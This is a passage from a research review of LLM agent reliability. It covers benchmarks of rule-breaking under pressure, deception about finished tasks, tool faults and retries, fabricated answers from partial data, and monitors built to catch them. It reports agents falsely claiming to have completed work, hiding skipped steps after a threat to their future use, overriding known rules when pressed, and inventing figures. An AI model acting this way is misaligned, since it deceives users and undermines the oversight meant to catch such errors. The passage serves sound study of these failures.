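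### Pressure as a property of the situation

Words like "pressure" invite the reader to imagine a stressed agent. Jiang and colleagues reject this reading, stating that agentic pressure "does not correspond to an internal psychological state of the model". They treat it as a feature of the situation in which the agent decides, and express it roughly as

pressure = S(work still required ÷ resources left × social urgency)

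where S stands for how sensitive a particular model is. They then suppose that the agent minimises

cost = pressure × chance of failing + penalty for breaking a rule

An agent that refuses an impossible task is certain to fail, so its loss equals the full pressure. If it breaks the rule and succeeds, it loses only the penalty. The formula therefore predicts that the agent will break the rule whenever pressure exceeds the penalty, and pressure grows as resources run out.

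Jiang and colleagues conclude from this that agents will inevitably drift away from safety rules when resources become scarce enough. The conclusion follows from the assumption that agents minimise this cost. The experiment measured none of the quantities in the formula, and they describe the equations as conceptual and not meant for calculation. Their results table repeats the numbers from the earlier paper, so it adds no independent evidence. They also call the first part of the cost "anxiety of failure", which brings back the psychology they had just excluded.

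### False reports about finished work

An agent can also mislead its user about a task without using a forbidden tool. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *AgentDecept*, using simulated everyday apps such as email, shopping and payments. From 257 tasks, they made 477 versions that put the agent under pressure. The pressure is explicit in 204 versions, where the agent receives a message with a competing order or a threat. In the other 273 it is implicit and comes from the initial context, the data, the tools' responses or a limit on queries.

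In one explicit task, a user wants the year's total of phone bills, but the agent receives a compliance notice to leave out January. The agent can comply honestly by saying that the total excludes January. In one implicit task, the agent must compare photos in a set of emails but may query the mailbox only once. The simulation enforces this limit by blocking further queries.

A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It counted three kinds of deception: false statements, omissions of important facts the agent already knew, and evasive wording about known problems. Admitting failure didn't count, and neither did relying on bad data the agent had no reason to doubt.

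Among runs that received a clear verdict, the deception rate ranged from zero (0 of 472 runs) for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate was 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra, though about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs received no clear verdict. For most models, the most common kind of deception was an outright false statement. In one mailbox-cleaning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. In a music task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a notice threatening its future use, skipped the songs it should have removed, and reported only the songs it had added.

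These rates don't show that pressure caused the deception. Every task also has a version without pressure, but the main results give deception rates only for the pressured versions. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived its user after an authority notice at the start, and reran them with the notice delayed. When the notice was scheduled for turn 15, six runs were still deceptive. In four of those, the agent had never received the notice, so the notice cannot have caused the deception.

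For most models, tasks with authority notices produced more deceptive runs than any other kind, but they also make up 190 of the 477 tasks. The query limits, which apply to 55 tasks, produced relatively few deceptive runs for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 FlashX and Qwen 3.8 Flash, even though these models' runs were especially long. The models may have been trying repeatedly to get the data, which would fit other evidence that agents that often retry tend to fail honestly.

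### From these results to starved agents

The argument that agents short of resources are less safe assumes that agents break rules more often under pressure. This is probably true of the models tested. All five models in Jiang and Tang's comparison followed fewer rules, and extra rounds alone can't easily explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's rise from 3.7% to 77.8%. The evidence is weaker for current models, because the rule-breaking experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The much newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra seldom or never deceived users under pressure, although making false reports is different from taking forbidden actions.

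The argument also holds only if pressure causes the rule-breaking. A critic can reply that a blocked route changes the incentives of any system that pursues a goal. For example, a navigation program whose usual road is closed will take a private one unless its instructions weigh heavily enough against it. PropensityBench supports this objection, since agents called the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average even without a pressure message.

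Jiang and Tang respond to the related claim that this is just reward hacking, where a system exploits a badly written goal. They point out that their agents had clear rules, acknowledged them and overrode them anyway. That rules out a misunderstanding, but it doesn't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of the blocked route. Even if the blocked route explains the violations, operators have little reason for comfort, because real shortages block routes too.

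It is harder to tell from messages about scarcity how real scarcity would affect a model. A model told that it has under 1% of its processing power left still runs at full speed. It may be responding to the message as a story, and models trained on human writing are trained on many stories in which desperate people bend rules. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that they apply pressure only through text, and argue that their results are therefore a lower bound because real stakes would create more pressure. That doesn't follow, because a model might be more careful when it believes the harm would be real.

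Real shortages can also affect agents differently from messages about shortages. An agent may not notice a memory or time limit until a process dies or the harness stops the run, and by then it may have no turns left to break a rule. AgentDecept's query limits come closer to real scarcity. They produced one vivid example of a false report, but the three models that worked longest under them had comparatively few deceptive runs.

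A model might also recognise that it is in a test. A system that never recovers, followed by messages from increasingly senior executives, would look odd to a person. Recognition could raise or lower the rates, since a model might behave better when watched or see no harm in using a pretend tool. Sehwag and colleagues had 54 reviewers check the scenarios for realism and removed the incoherent ones. This shows that people found the remaining scenarios plausible, but models may still have recognised them as tests. Sehwag and colleagues also say their method is not a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to defeat a model's safety training. Their messages describe ordinary workplace demands and don't adapt to the model's replies.

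Finally, the agent needs access to a forbidden option. PropensityBench provides a forbidden tool that is easier to use than the permitted one. Sehwag and colleagues designed it this way to learn what models would do if other safeguards failed. Their percentages therefore apply to agents that already have a dangerous tool, and an operator can often avoid the problem by not providing one. This is harder when the risky action uses an ordinary tool, as when the travel agent booked a flight.

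There is evidence that some models will use a method they know is forbidden when the permitted one fails and messages keep demanding a result. It is still unclear whether a shortage of memory, time or tokens has this effect by itself. A better experiment would separately vary the message and whether the permitted method is blocked, and give every run the same number of turns.

### What removing the pressure restores

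Jiang and Tang tried to remove the pressure by splitting the agent in two. The part that makes decisions plans from the task and the rules, without seeing the urgent wording or the repeated failures. Under high pressure, the split raised the share of rules followed from 46.8% to 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 32.8% to 35.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o. These gains reversed about 40%, 20% and 10% of the three models' declines under pressure. Under low pressure, however, the split lowered Qwen3-32B's share from 45.8% to 40.1%.

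Jiang and Tang conclude that perceived pressure, rather than task complexity, makes agents break rules. Their results only partly support this. GPT-4o still showed nine-tenths of its loss when the part that makes decisions was shielded from pressure, so the conflict between the goal and the rule probably caused most of the loss, unless the shielding let some pressure through.

Simpler remedies gave mixed results. Prominent, repeated reminders of the rules raised Qwen3-32B to 40.9% under high pressure, higher than the split did, but lowered GPT-4o to 51.1%. GPT-4o also fell, to 52.9%, when asked to criticise its own plan before acting. In preliminary tests, a separate check of each plan before execution improved results by only 3.2%.

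Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-following fell from 69.2% to 46.8% when rules conflicted with the user's goal under high pressure. Hiding the pressure from the part of the agent that makes decisions raised the rate to 55.8%.

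## Tools that time out, refuse or stop working

In the pressure experiments, researchers often blocked the permitted route to see whether the agent would take a forbidden one. Tools also break in ordinary use, when a server crashes, a password expires or a company changes its software. The agent then has to try again, find another way to get the data, or tell the user it can't do the job.

### The path of a tool call

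When a model calls a tool, it writes the tool's name and the arguments, such as a file name or a date, in a fixed format. The harness often passes this request to a server, the program that offers the tool. The server may need to contact a database or another company's service before it can reply to the model through the harness.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a vendor-neutral standard for messages between the harness and the server. A harness that follows it can use any tool whose server also follows it.

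A tool call can fail at several points. The server may be down, refuse the request, or take so long that the harness stops waiting. It may also return wrong data that looks valid, which is a separate problem because the agent sees no error. The harness can also lose its connection to the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites the AgentChaos benchmark, which injects faults into that connection and reports drops in success of up to 50 points.

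### What a retry is worth

Outages differ in how long they last. A transient fault, such as a dropped connection, clears by itself. An intermittent fault comes and goes, as when a server fails whenever traffic is heavy. A permanent fault, such as a revoked password, lasts until somebody repairs it.

If each retry succeeds with probability r, then n retries recover this share of failures:

recovered = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

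If each retry has a 50% chance of success (r = 0.5), two retries recover 1 − 0.5² = 75% of transient failures. Retries can't recover permanent faults, for which r is zero. If half of an agent's faults are transient and half permanent, two retries recover 37.5% of them, and no number of retries can recover more than half. This calculation overestimates recovery from intermittent faults, because a retry one second later will probably fall in the same burst of failures. Waiting longer between attempts helps.

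An agent can still get past a permanent fault if it has another route to the data. Every task in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* had a second route. Timeouts cleared on half of all retries, and agents ended with the correct result in 60.0% of runs with a timeout. "Not found" errors never cleared, yet agents still got the correct result in 58.6% of those runs. When permission was refused, they succeeded in only 6.6% of runs and honestly reported the failure in 78.1%. Reporting the failure may often be the right response, since working around a refusal may break a rule.

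Retrying after a timeout can also do damage. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes timeouts where the server carries out the request but its reply never reaches the agent. If the request was a refund, a retry may pay the customer twice, while giving up may leave the agent unsure whether it paid at all. Many services solve this with an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out again.

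The key works only if the agent reuses it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether agents do this on simulated software tasks by adding a second, useless key to the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the valid key in 40 of 40 decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it in 39 of 40 when the extra key's label was "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key".

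### Faults drawn from bug reports

How much retries help therefore depends on the mix of faults an agent meets. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) estimated that mix from bug reports and proposed code changes in 1,774 open-source projects that provide MCP tools. The researchers had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussion threads by the kind of failure and how long it lasted. Most threads described no failure. Among the 13,824 with a usable label, 91.3% of the failures were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. Explicit error messages made up 71.2% of the failures, wrong or malformed content 19.1%, and late or missing replies 9.7%.

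These figures don't measure how often tools fail in use. Few people file a bug report about a timeout that clears on the second try, so bug reports overrepresent permanent faults. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the mix of faults as a stress test.

They built the mix into MCP-Injector, software that sits between the harness and the server and deliberately causes faults. They then tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, in three harnesses. Each combination of model and harness attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: without the injector, with the injector passing every call through unchanged, and with faults. GPT-4o mini scored each finished run five times on a scale of 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median. Unfinished runs scored zero.

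Faults reduced the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23. Completion rates fell much less, from 95–100% across the combinations of model and harness to 88–97%. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell from 8.26 to 3.53, so an operator who watched only for crashes would miss most of the decline.

Faults had a larger effect than the average suggests, because 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition never encountered one. In 29 of those runs the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26 the injector had selected an intermittent fault that was never triggered. Excluding these 55 runs, the score fell from 8.15 to 2.72.

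The injector usually selected one fault at the agent's first tool call. If the fault was permanent, it affected every later call to every tool. Most runs therefore had no properly working tool from the start, and the number of faults in a run made no measurable difference to its score. The experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of a total outage than that of somewhat unreliable tools.

### Model size and harness

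The larger model did not handle faults better than the smaller one. Among finished runs, the two models scored about the same without faults (8.37 for the larger and 8.13 for the smaller). With faults, the larger model scored slightly higher (3.68 against 3.26), but both kept a similar share of their original score. The larger model finished fewer runs under faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but about half of that gap existed without faults, and the rest could be chance.

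The researchers found no benefit from scale, but this doesn't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". The confidence interval for the difference in the share of the score retained runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so there could be a real effect in either direction. Two models from one family are also weak evidence about models in general.

The harness may matter more. The three harnesses were the planning harness that comes with MCP-Bench and two popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK. MCP-Bench is the benchmark that supplied the method for generating the tasks.

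| Under faults | LangChain | OpenAI Agents SDK | MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished, smaller model | 97.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Runs finished, larger model | 94.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Average faults per run | 2.3 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| Next step: another tool | 33% | 33% | 68% |
| Next step: same tool again | 24% | 18% | 21% |
| Next step: no more tool calls | 44% | 49% | 11% |

The last three rows show the agent's next step after a faulty call. The MCP-Bench harness prompts the model for a new list of tool calls in every round, which encourages it to try something else. The other two harnesses end the run when the model replies without calling a tool, so the model can give up more easily.

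Faults lowered the scores of agents in LangChain by 4.26 points. The drop was 0.93 points larger in the MCP-Bench harness (p = 0.048) and 0.84 points larger in OpenAI's kit (p = 0.074). Iannillo and colleagues call the evidence for these differences suggestive, which seems right because they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even if the differences are real, they are small compared with the drop in all three harnesses.

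### Answers that never used a tool

Part of LangChain's advantage may come from agents that ignored their tools, since an agent that never calls a tool can't lose points when the tool fails. The researchers counted a run as tool bypass when the judge gave it at least 4 for fulfilling the task but less than 2 for using suitable tools. They found 27 such runs out of 450 under faults, 14 of them in LangChain. But they also found 21 out of 450 when the injector passed calls through and 16 out of 450 without the injector, so agents were skipping tools even when nothing was broken.

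In one such run, the larger model did a set of unit conversions from memory. It scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Memory may be good enough for converting miles to kilometres, but a user who reads a similar answer about today's exchange rates can't tell that the agent never looked them up. When Iannillo and colleagues gave no credit for fulfilling a task without suitable tool use, the fall in the fulfilment score grew from 58% to 63%.

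The automated judge sometimes missed this behaviour. In a task about upcoming AI conferences, the agent noted in its reasoning that its tool calls had failed and that it would have to rely on what it knew. The judge still gave the run 9.8 for tool use. The scores may therefore understate the drop in answers based on real data.

The tasks were also easy, and agents completed them almost perfectly when the tools worked. Each task used a single server. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were transient or intermittent, so the experiment can't show how these agents handle brief outages.

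### Losses that better handling can't prevent

When no available tool can supply the data a task needs, an agent cannot complete the task and can at best report that it can't. MCP-Injector's permanent faults caused a lot of this unavoidable loss in performance because switching tools could not help. The average score fell by 97% on a task about current trends in video games but by only 19% on unit conversion, because the model could do the arithmetic itself.

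The scoring doesn't separate unavoidable losses from avoidable ones. One agent reported that it couldn't reach the map search it needed and offered to try a different approach. It scored zero on every measure, the same as agents that gave a useless reply. The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 includes honest reports of failure that a user could have acted on, so it doesn't measure how much a better agent would recover.

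Some of the loss was avoidable. Iannillo and colleagues read the larger model's reasoning in the MCP-Bench harness and found no case where it determined whether a fault was temporary or permanent. It usually treated the fault as an error in its own request, changed a detail and tried again. In a LangChain run, an agent with a broken fortune-telling tool took four rounds to guess at the correct format. In 38 runs across all harnesses, the agent called a failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest streak had 12 retries. The agent could have used that time and those tokens to try another approach or write a clear report.

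*When Tools Fail* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of poor handling. In some tasks in its benchmark, ToolMaze, the agent can take another route after a permanent failure, while in others it must stop. One agent neither retried nor tried the alternative. Another noticed that a tool's output was corrupt but still passed it to the next tool.

Clearer error reports can recover some of this loss. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites a test on ToolMaze in which monitoring software attached a note to each faulty result, naming what was wrong and which tools could help. Success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. But more detail doesn't always help. The same paper cites a finding that, for agents that write database queries, the database's raw error message works about as well as a fuller explanation.

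### Why another test found almost no loss

Rabanser and colleagues reported near-perfect robustness for most of their 15 models when each call had a 0.2 probability of a fault. The experiment that found a 60% fall in scores tested very different outages, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Differences in how long the faults lasted probably explain most of the gap. If the Princeton experiments followed their pseudocode, automatic retries hid most faults from the agent. Each new call also had its own small chance of failing, so an agent that repeated a failed call had about a 98% chance of success, whereas repeating a call cannot overcome one of MCP-Injector's permanent faults.

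The Princeton agents could also switch to another tool when a call failed. On GAIA they could browse the web, run code and read files, and a fault in one call left the other tools working. MCP-Injector's faults, by contrast, affected every tool at once.

The models differed too. Rabanser and colleagues tested commercial models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are probably more capable than the two open-weight models. But they also tested models from 2024, and most of their models scored near the maximum, so capability is unlikely to be the main reason for the different results. Running the same models on both sets of faults would show how much it contributes. For now, the two results suggest that agents lose little performance when failures are brief and isolated, and most of it when none of their tools work.

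*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, on 20 tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets, with only two trials per setting. Agents completed 98.75% of runs when timeouts were the only fault, and 93.75% when the only fault was rate limits, where a server rejects calls because it has received too many. Each group had 80 runs, so the difference is four runs. Gupta noticed that agents tended to abandon a task after a rate-limit error, although many such limits clear if the caller waits.

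He also compared a plain agent with one that writes a critique of its failed attempt before trying again. The plain agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the one that writes critiques from 35 of 52. These results give no evidence that the critique helps, but the sample is too small to show that it does harm.

### Matching the recovery to the fault

Retrying makes sense after a dropped connection but not after a malformed request, which will fail the same way every time. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, built control software that monitors each tool call for signs of trouble, classifies the likely cause and picks a remedy. After a timeout, it waits and retries or switches to an equivalent tool. It repairs arguments that the server rejected and refetches data that is out of date. It then checks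 the result, and it stops after a fixed number of attempts.

In a test on 100 simulated tasks, at six levels of fault frequency, 70.1% of runs succeeded without any recovery. Plain retries raised the rate to 94.5%, and targeted recovery to 98.8%. Plain retries achieved most of the gain, with fewer extra calls than targeted recovery.

Targeting mattered most when attempts were scarce:

| Recovery attempts allowed | Plain retries | Targeted recovery |
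|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 100.0% |

The benefit came from using the diagnosis to choose the remedy. In a separate test, success fell from 99.3% to 95.7% when the researchers removed the step that classifies the fault, and it fell by the same amount when they kept that step but stopped using it to choose the remedy.

These results are probably optimistic. The main experiment simulated the model's behaviour as well as the tools, and the researchers wrote both the faults and the remedies. They also drew faults again on each recovery attempt, so no fault was permanent. Plain retries succeeded in 64.4% of runs with an "unavailable" tool, which could not have happened if the tool had stayed unavailable. In a small test with a live model, every strategy completed all 30 of its runs, so it could not show whether targeting helps a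 real agent finish more tasks.

The simplest sensible arrangement for an operator is to have the harness retry a few times, with a delay between attempts, when an error is of a kind that usually clears. For other errors, the agent should immediately switch to another tool or report the failure honestly. The harness can often distinguish the two kinds by error code, so the decision needn't be left to the model. Retries of actions such as payments also need an idempotency key, so that the same action isn't carried out twice.

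The average task score of two open-weight models fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when their tools failed. Almost all of these failures were permanent. In a separate simulation with recoverable faults, plain retries gave a success rate of 94.5%, and choosing the remedy by type of fault raised it to 98.8%.

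## Tools that return partial, stale or wrong data

A tool can also return data that looks normal but is incomplete, out of date or wrong. Because the tool reports no error, the agent has no signal to stop and carries on with the task.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes a case similar to the March sales table. An agent had to add up the revenue in a table, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added those rows correctly but reported the result as "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was $48,750.

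### The Carnegie Mellon experiment

Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the test behind this example. Their agents worked with real files, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, so permission errors, for instance, came from the operating system itself. The researchers wrote 30 tasks, which required a minimum of two to seven tool calls depending on the task, and introduced nine types of fault at fixed points. Four agents produced 2,100 runs with faults.

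Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the correct one. It counted a run as fabricated if the agent asserted a specific wrong or unsupported result, so the total of 32,000 counts as fabricated even though the agent didn't make it up. Honest failures include runs that ended with no answer. This grading seems reliable, since two other models applied it to a sample and agreed on 94% of runs. They agreed on only 67% when naming the behaviour behind each failure, such as a retry loop.

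| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Haiku and DeepSeek gave correct answers almost equally often, but Haiku fabricated a result in about half of the runs it got wrong, while DeepSeek did so in about one in six. Someone using Haiku would have more trouble telling which answers to trust.

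The results also varied by type of fault:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
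| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data caused the most fabrication for every agent, including DeepSeek, which fabricated in 27.2% of those runs. The average of 38.3% probably understates the danger, because the fault changed nothing in 101 of the 324 runs. In those runs, either the agent never made the targeted call or the call returned something the software couldn't shorten, such as a single row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate there was about 56%. But the rates also include any mistakes the agents would have made with working tools.

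The type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the model explains 3.8%. Because the first share is 1.6 times the second, the researchers conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Most of the variation, however, must come from something else, such as the task or chance.

### Changing only the returned content

The nine faults differ in more than what the agent reads. They affect different tools, and some clear on a retry. The researchers therefore ran another test on 27 tasks, in which the fault always hit the same tool at the same point and only the returned content changed:

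| Returned content | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents fabricated more than twice as often with partial data as with a denial. This is the study's best evidence that the returned content itself causes the fabrication. DeepSeek's rate was 25% with partial data and zero with a denial. The smallest Llama model's rates were close, at 37% and 33%, so a weak model may invent a result whatever the tool returns.

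The share of correct answers rose while the share of honest failures hardly changed, which suggests that a denial helped mainly by sending the agent to another source. In the main experiment, agents that were refused permission to read a file seldom got the right answer, probably because the operating system also blocked other ways of reading it.

### Accepting bad data the first time

The study found no sign that agents are more likely to make up a result after many failed attempts, when they have nearly run out of steps. When a fault was persistent and the agent retried a visibly failing call three or more times, it fabricated a result in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%. When it retried at most once, it fabricated in 20.7%.

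These figures make retrying look more helpful than it probably is. A call that returns partial data doesn't visibly fail, so the runs most prone to fabrication automatically fall in the group with few retries. For refused permissions and missing logins, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Repeated failure therefore doesn't seem to cause fabrication, but there is also little evidence that retrying reduces it.

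The researchers instead propose "silent ingestion", in which agents accept bad data when they first receive it. The faulty call returned partial or garbled data in 609 runs. In 554 of them, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more times would have helped, and it often wouldn't have, because these faults returned bad data on every attempt.

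Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, cite a similar result from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026). That benchmark tests agents on 1,024 exact values, such as an account balance, from fictional company systems, so a model can't know them from its training. Agents invented values mainly when nothing signalled that the tool had failed.

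A wrong value that the agent only reads may leave no trace in the systems the agent works on. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, runs with a corrupted value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. A test that inspects only the final database would therefore show almost no effect from the corruption, even if the agent had given the user a false figure.

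### Results for stronger models

Three of the four Carnegie Mellon agents are small or old models. Tests of stronger ones suggest that they also accept bad data.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026), agents searched the web, but another model rewrote the results to support a plausible false answer. Fourteen models, most of them small or mid-sized, repeated the false answer 68.0% of the time on average. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated it about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, these four repeated it 33.3–40.0% of the time.

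Agents often have good reason to trust a search result over their memory, especially for facts that change, and the rewriting had removed the right answer from the results. Trusting the tool is harder to defend in arithmetic. Yang and colleagues also altered the numbers returned when agents ran a program to do a calculation. Four small OpenAI models could solve 85–94% of the problems unaided, but they still reported the altered number on 49–60% of the problems they could solve. Across both tools, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user about it.

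On ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks when the tools worked, 49.0% when a tool returned an error once, and 5.8% when a tool returned a wrong result once. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a location record that put a pedestrian in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the eleven models tested flagged the discrepancy.

Dip and colleagues asked agents to count the records in a catalogue that matched several conditions, using a service that silently ignored or misread part of the request. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of these runs, compared with an average of 74.0% for seven open models. When the service worked, its accuracy was 98.6%. The faulty service returned only a count, with no sign of the fault, so a model that reliably carries out the query will reliably report the wrong number.

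### Checking answers against what the tools returned

The Carnegie Mellon researchers built a monitor to catch fabricated answers. Once an error has appeared, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitors the run and may prompt the agent to change course. When the agent submits its answer, ordinary code searches the tool outputs for the answer's main figures and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. A model then checks whether the answer addresses the user's question. If the answer fails a check, the monitor returns the reason, and the agent may revise the answer once.

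The code does most of the final checking because a language model was bad at it. An early version asked the model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the model's check on the question, correct answers were at 54.7% and fabrication at 13.4%. Fabrication fell for every agent, but Haiku's correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with about 11 steps by the agent itself. The monitor uses a stronger model than any of the agents, so part of the gain may come from better advice on what to try next. An operator already using a leading model might gain less.

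The monitor did much less for partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs, because it responds to errors and none had appeared. The final check can also miss a wrong total when rows are missing. The code would reject a sales figure of 61,000 if that number was neither in a tool output nor the sum of the retrieved rows. But it would accept 32,000 if the retrieved rows added up to that, even though the data was incomplete.

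### Instructions to be honest or careful

A simpler fix is to tell the agent to report missing data and never to state a value that no tool returned. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, this lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, while the share of correct answers barely changed, at 44.9%. It worked best when the agent could see an error, as with refused permissions, where fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 40%, since an agent that treats its data as complete has nothing to report.

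*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found larger gains after visible failures. Across six models and 3,600 responses, agents falsely claimed success in 22.8% of cases. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and a required format for reporting the evidence reduced it to 0.8%. All the tasks were blocked, so the results provide little evidence about agents that don't know anything has gone wrong.

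Asking agents to check their data has had mixed results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, when two Claude models were told to check each tool result, their detection of wrong values stayed at about 60%. When Yang and colleagues told agents to verify results that conflicted with what they knew, the agents repeated altered calculations less often (30.4% of runs, down from 40.2%), but repeated false search results almost as often as before (70.0%, down from 75.4%).

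On ToolMaze, by contrast, a prompt warning that tools might fail raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.8% to 43.3% when a tool returned a wrong result once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.8% to 27.8%. One likely reason is that ToolMaze's wrong results can include impossible values, such as a negative number of items in stock. An agent warned about failures can recognise these, whereas a table that ends early may contain nothing odd.

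### Keeping the reasoning step

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also had their agents act without writing out their reasoning first. The share of correct answers stayed at 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% on partial data. An operator who switches reasoning off to save tokens might get more invented results without seeing any change in the success rate.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* seems to contradict this. It found that three reasoning models pointed out faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. But the study counted only what agents wrote after a tool call, so a fault would count as missed if a model noticed it in hidden reasoning but didn't mention it. Yang and colleagues measured the final answer instead, and found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models repeated false search results 18 to 19 points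 less often than the ordinary versions.

An agent may notice bad data while reasoning and still use it. When the two Qwen reasoning models reported an altered calculation, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of cases and the correct value in 64–73%.

### Answers fully supported by incomplete data

Many systems have a second model verify that the tool outputs support an agent's answer. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) shows why this check can fail. A research assistant for a historical archive had a search tool that returned at most 20 documents. The tool's output for 1920 began "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772. If an agent reported 20 documents in total, its answer matched the tool's output, so a verifier reading the same output could not detect the error.

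Jeffries tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the original output and with a corrected version that gave the true total and stated that the list was incomplete. The share of answers making unsupported claims about totals fell from 62% to zero. He made a similar correction to a tool that reported searching a document's full text when it had read only the first million characters, and the share of answers making unsupported claims fell from 100% to 8%.

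He then gave three verifiers the same false answers alongside each version of the output. On totals, search coverage and estimated page numbers, they accepted the false answer all 90 times with the original wording and rejected it all 90 times with the corrected wording. A further test used 46 false answers that agents had written. Asking the verifiers whether an answer was correct, instead of whether the output supported it, made no difference by itself. They rejected every false answer only when they also received the missing facts.

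Jeffries chose these cases because he knew the tools' output was misleading, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is. The corrected wording also told agents how to treat the missing data, which may explain part of the improvement. Agents still confused document numbers with page-scan numbers in 94% of answers after the output labelled them. Jeffries recommends that software enforce that distinction.

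### Why retries don't fix stale data

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) lets developers test repairs against a particular fault. It records a run with working tools, replays it with one tool response changed, and then replays the same fault with a repair in place. Mazumder and Lia tried it on five agent setups, two using Gemini 2.5 Flash and one each using DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. They ran each setup through 120 scenarios covering 12 fault types.

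Of the five agents, the best, which used DeepSeek, passed 105 scenarios, and the worst, which used Llama, passed 77. Together they passed 184 of 200 tests in which a tool failed to run properly, such as by timing out, but only 95 of 200 in which the data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one of the stale-data tests, a user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of the 2024 figure of 1.43 billion. The tool's output included the year, but three of the five agents presented the old figure as current.

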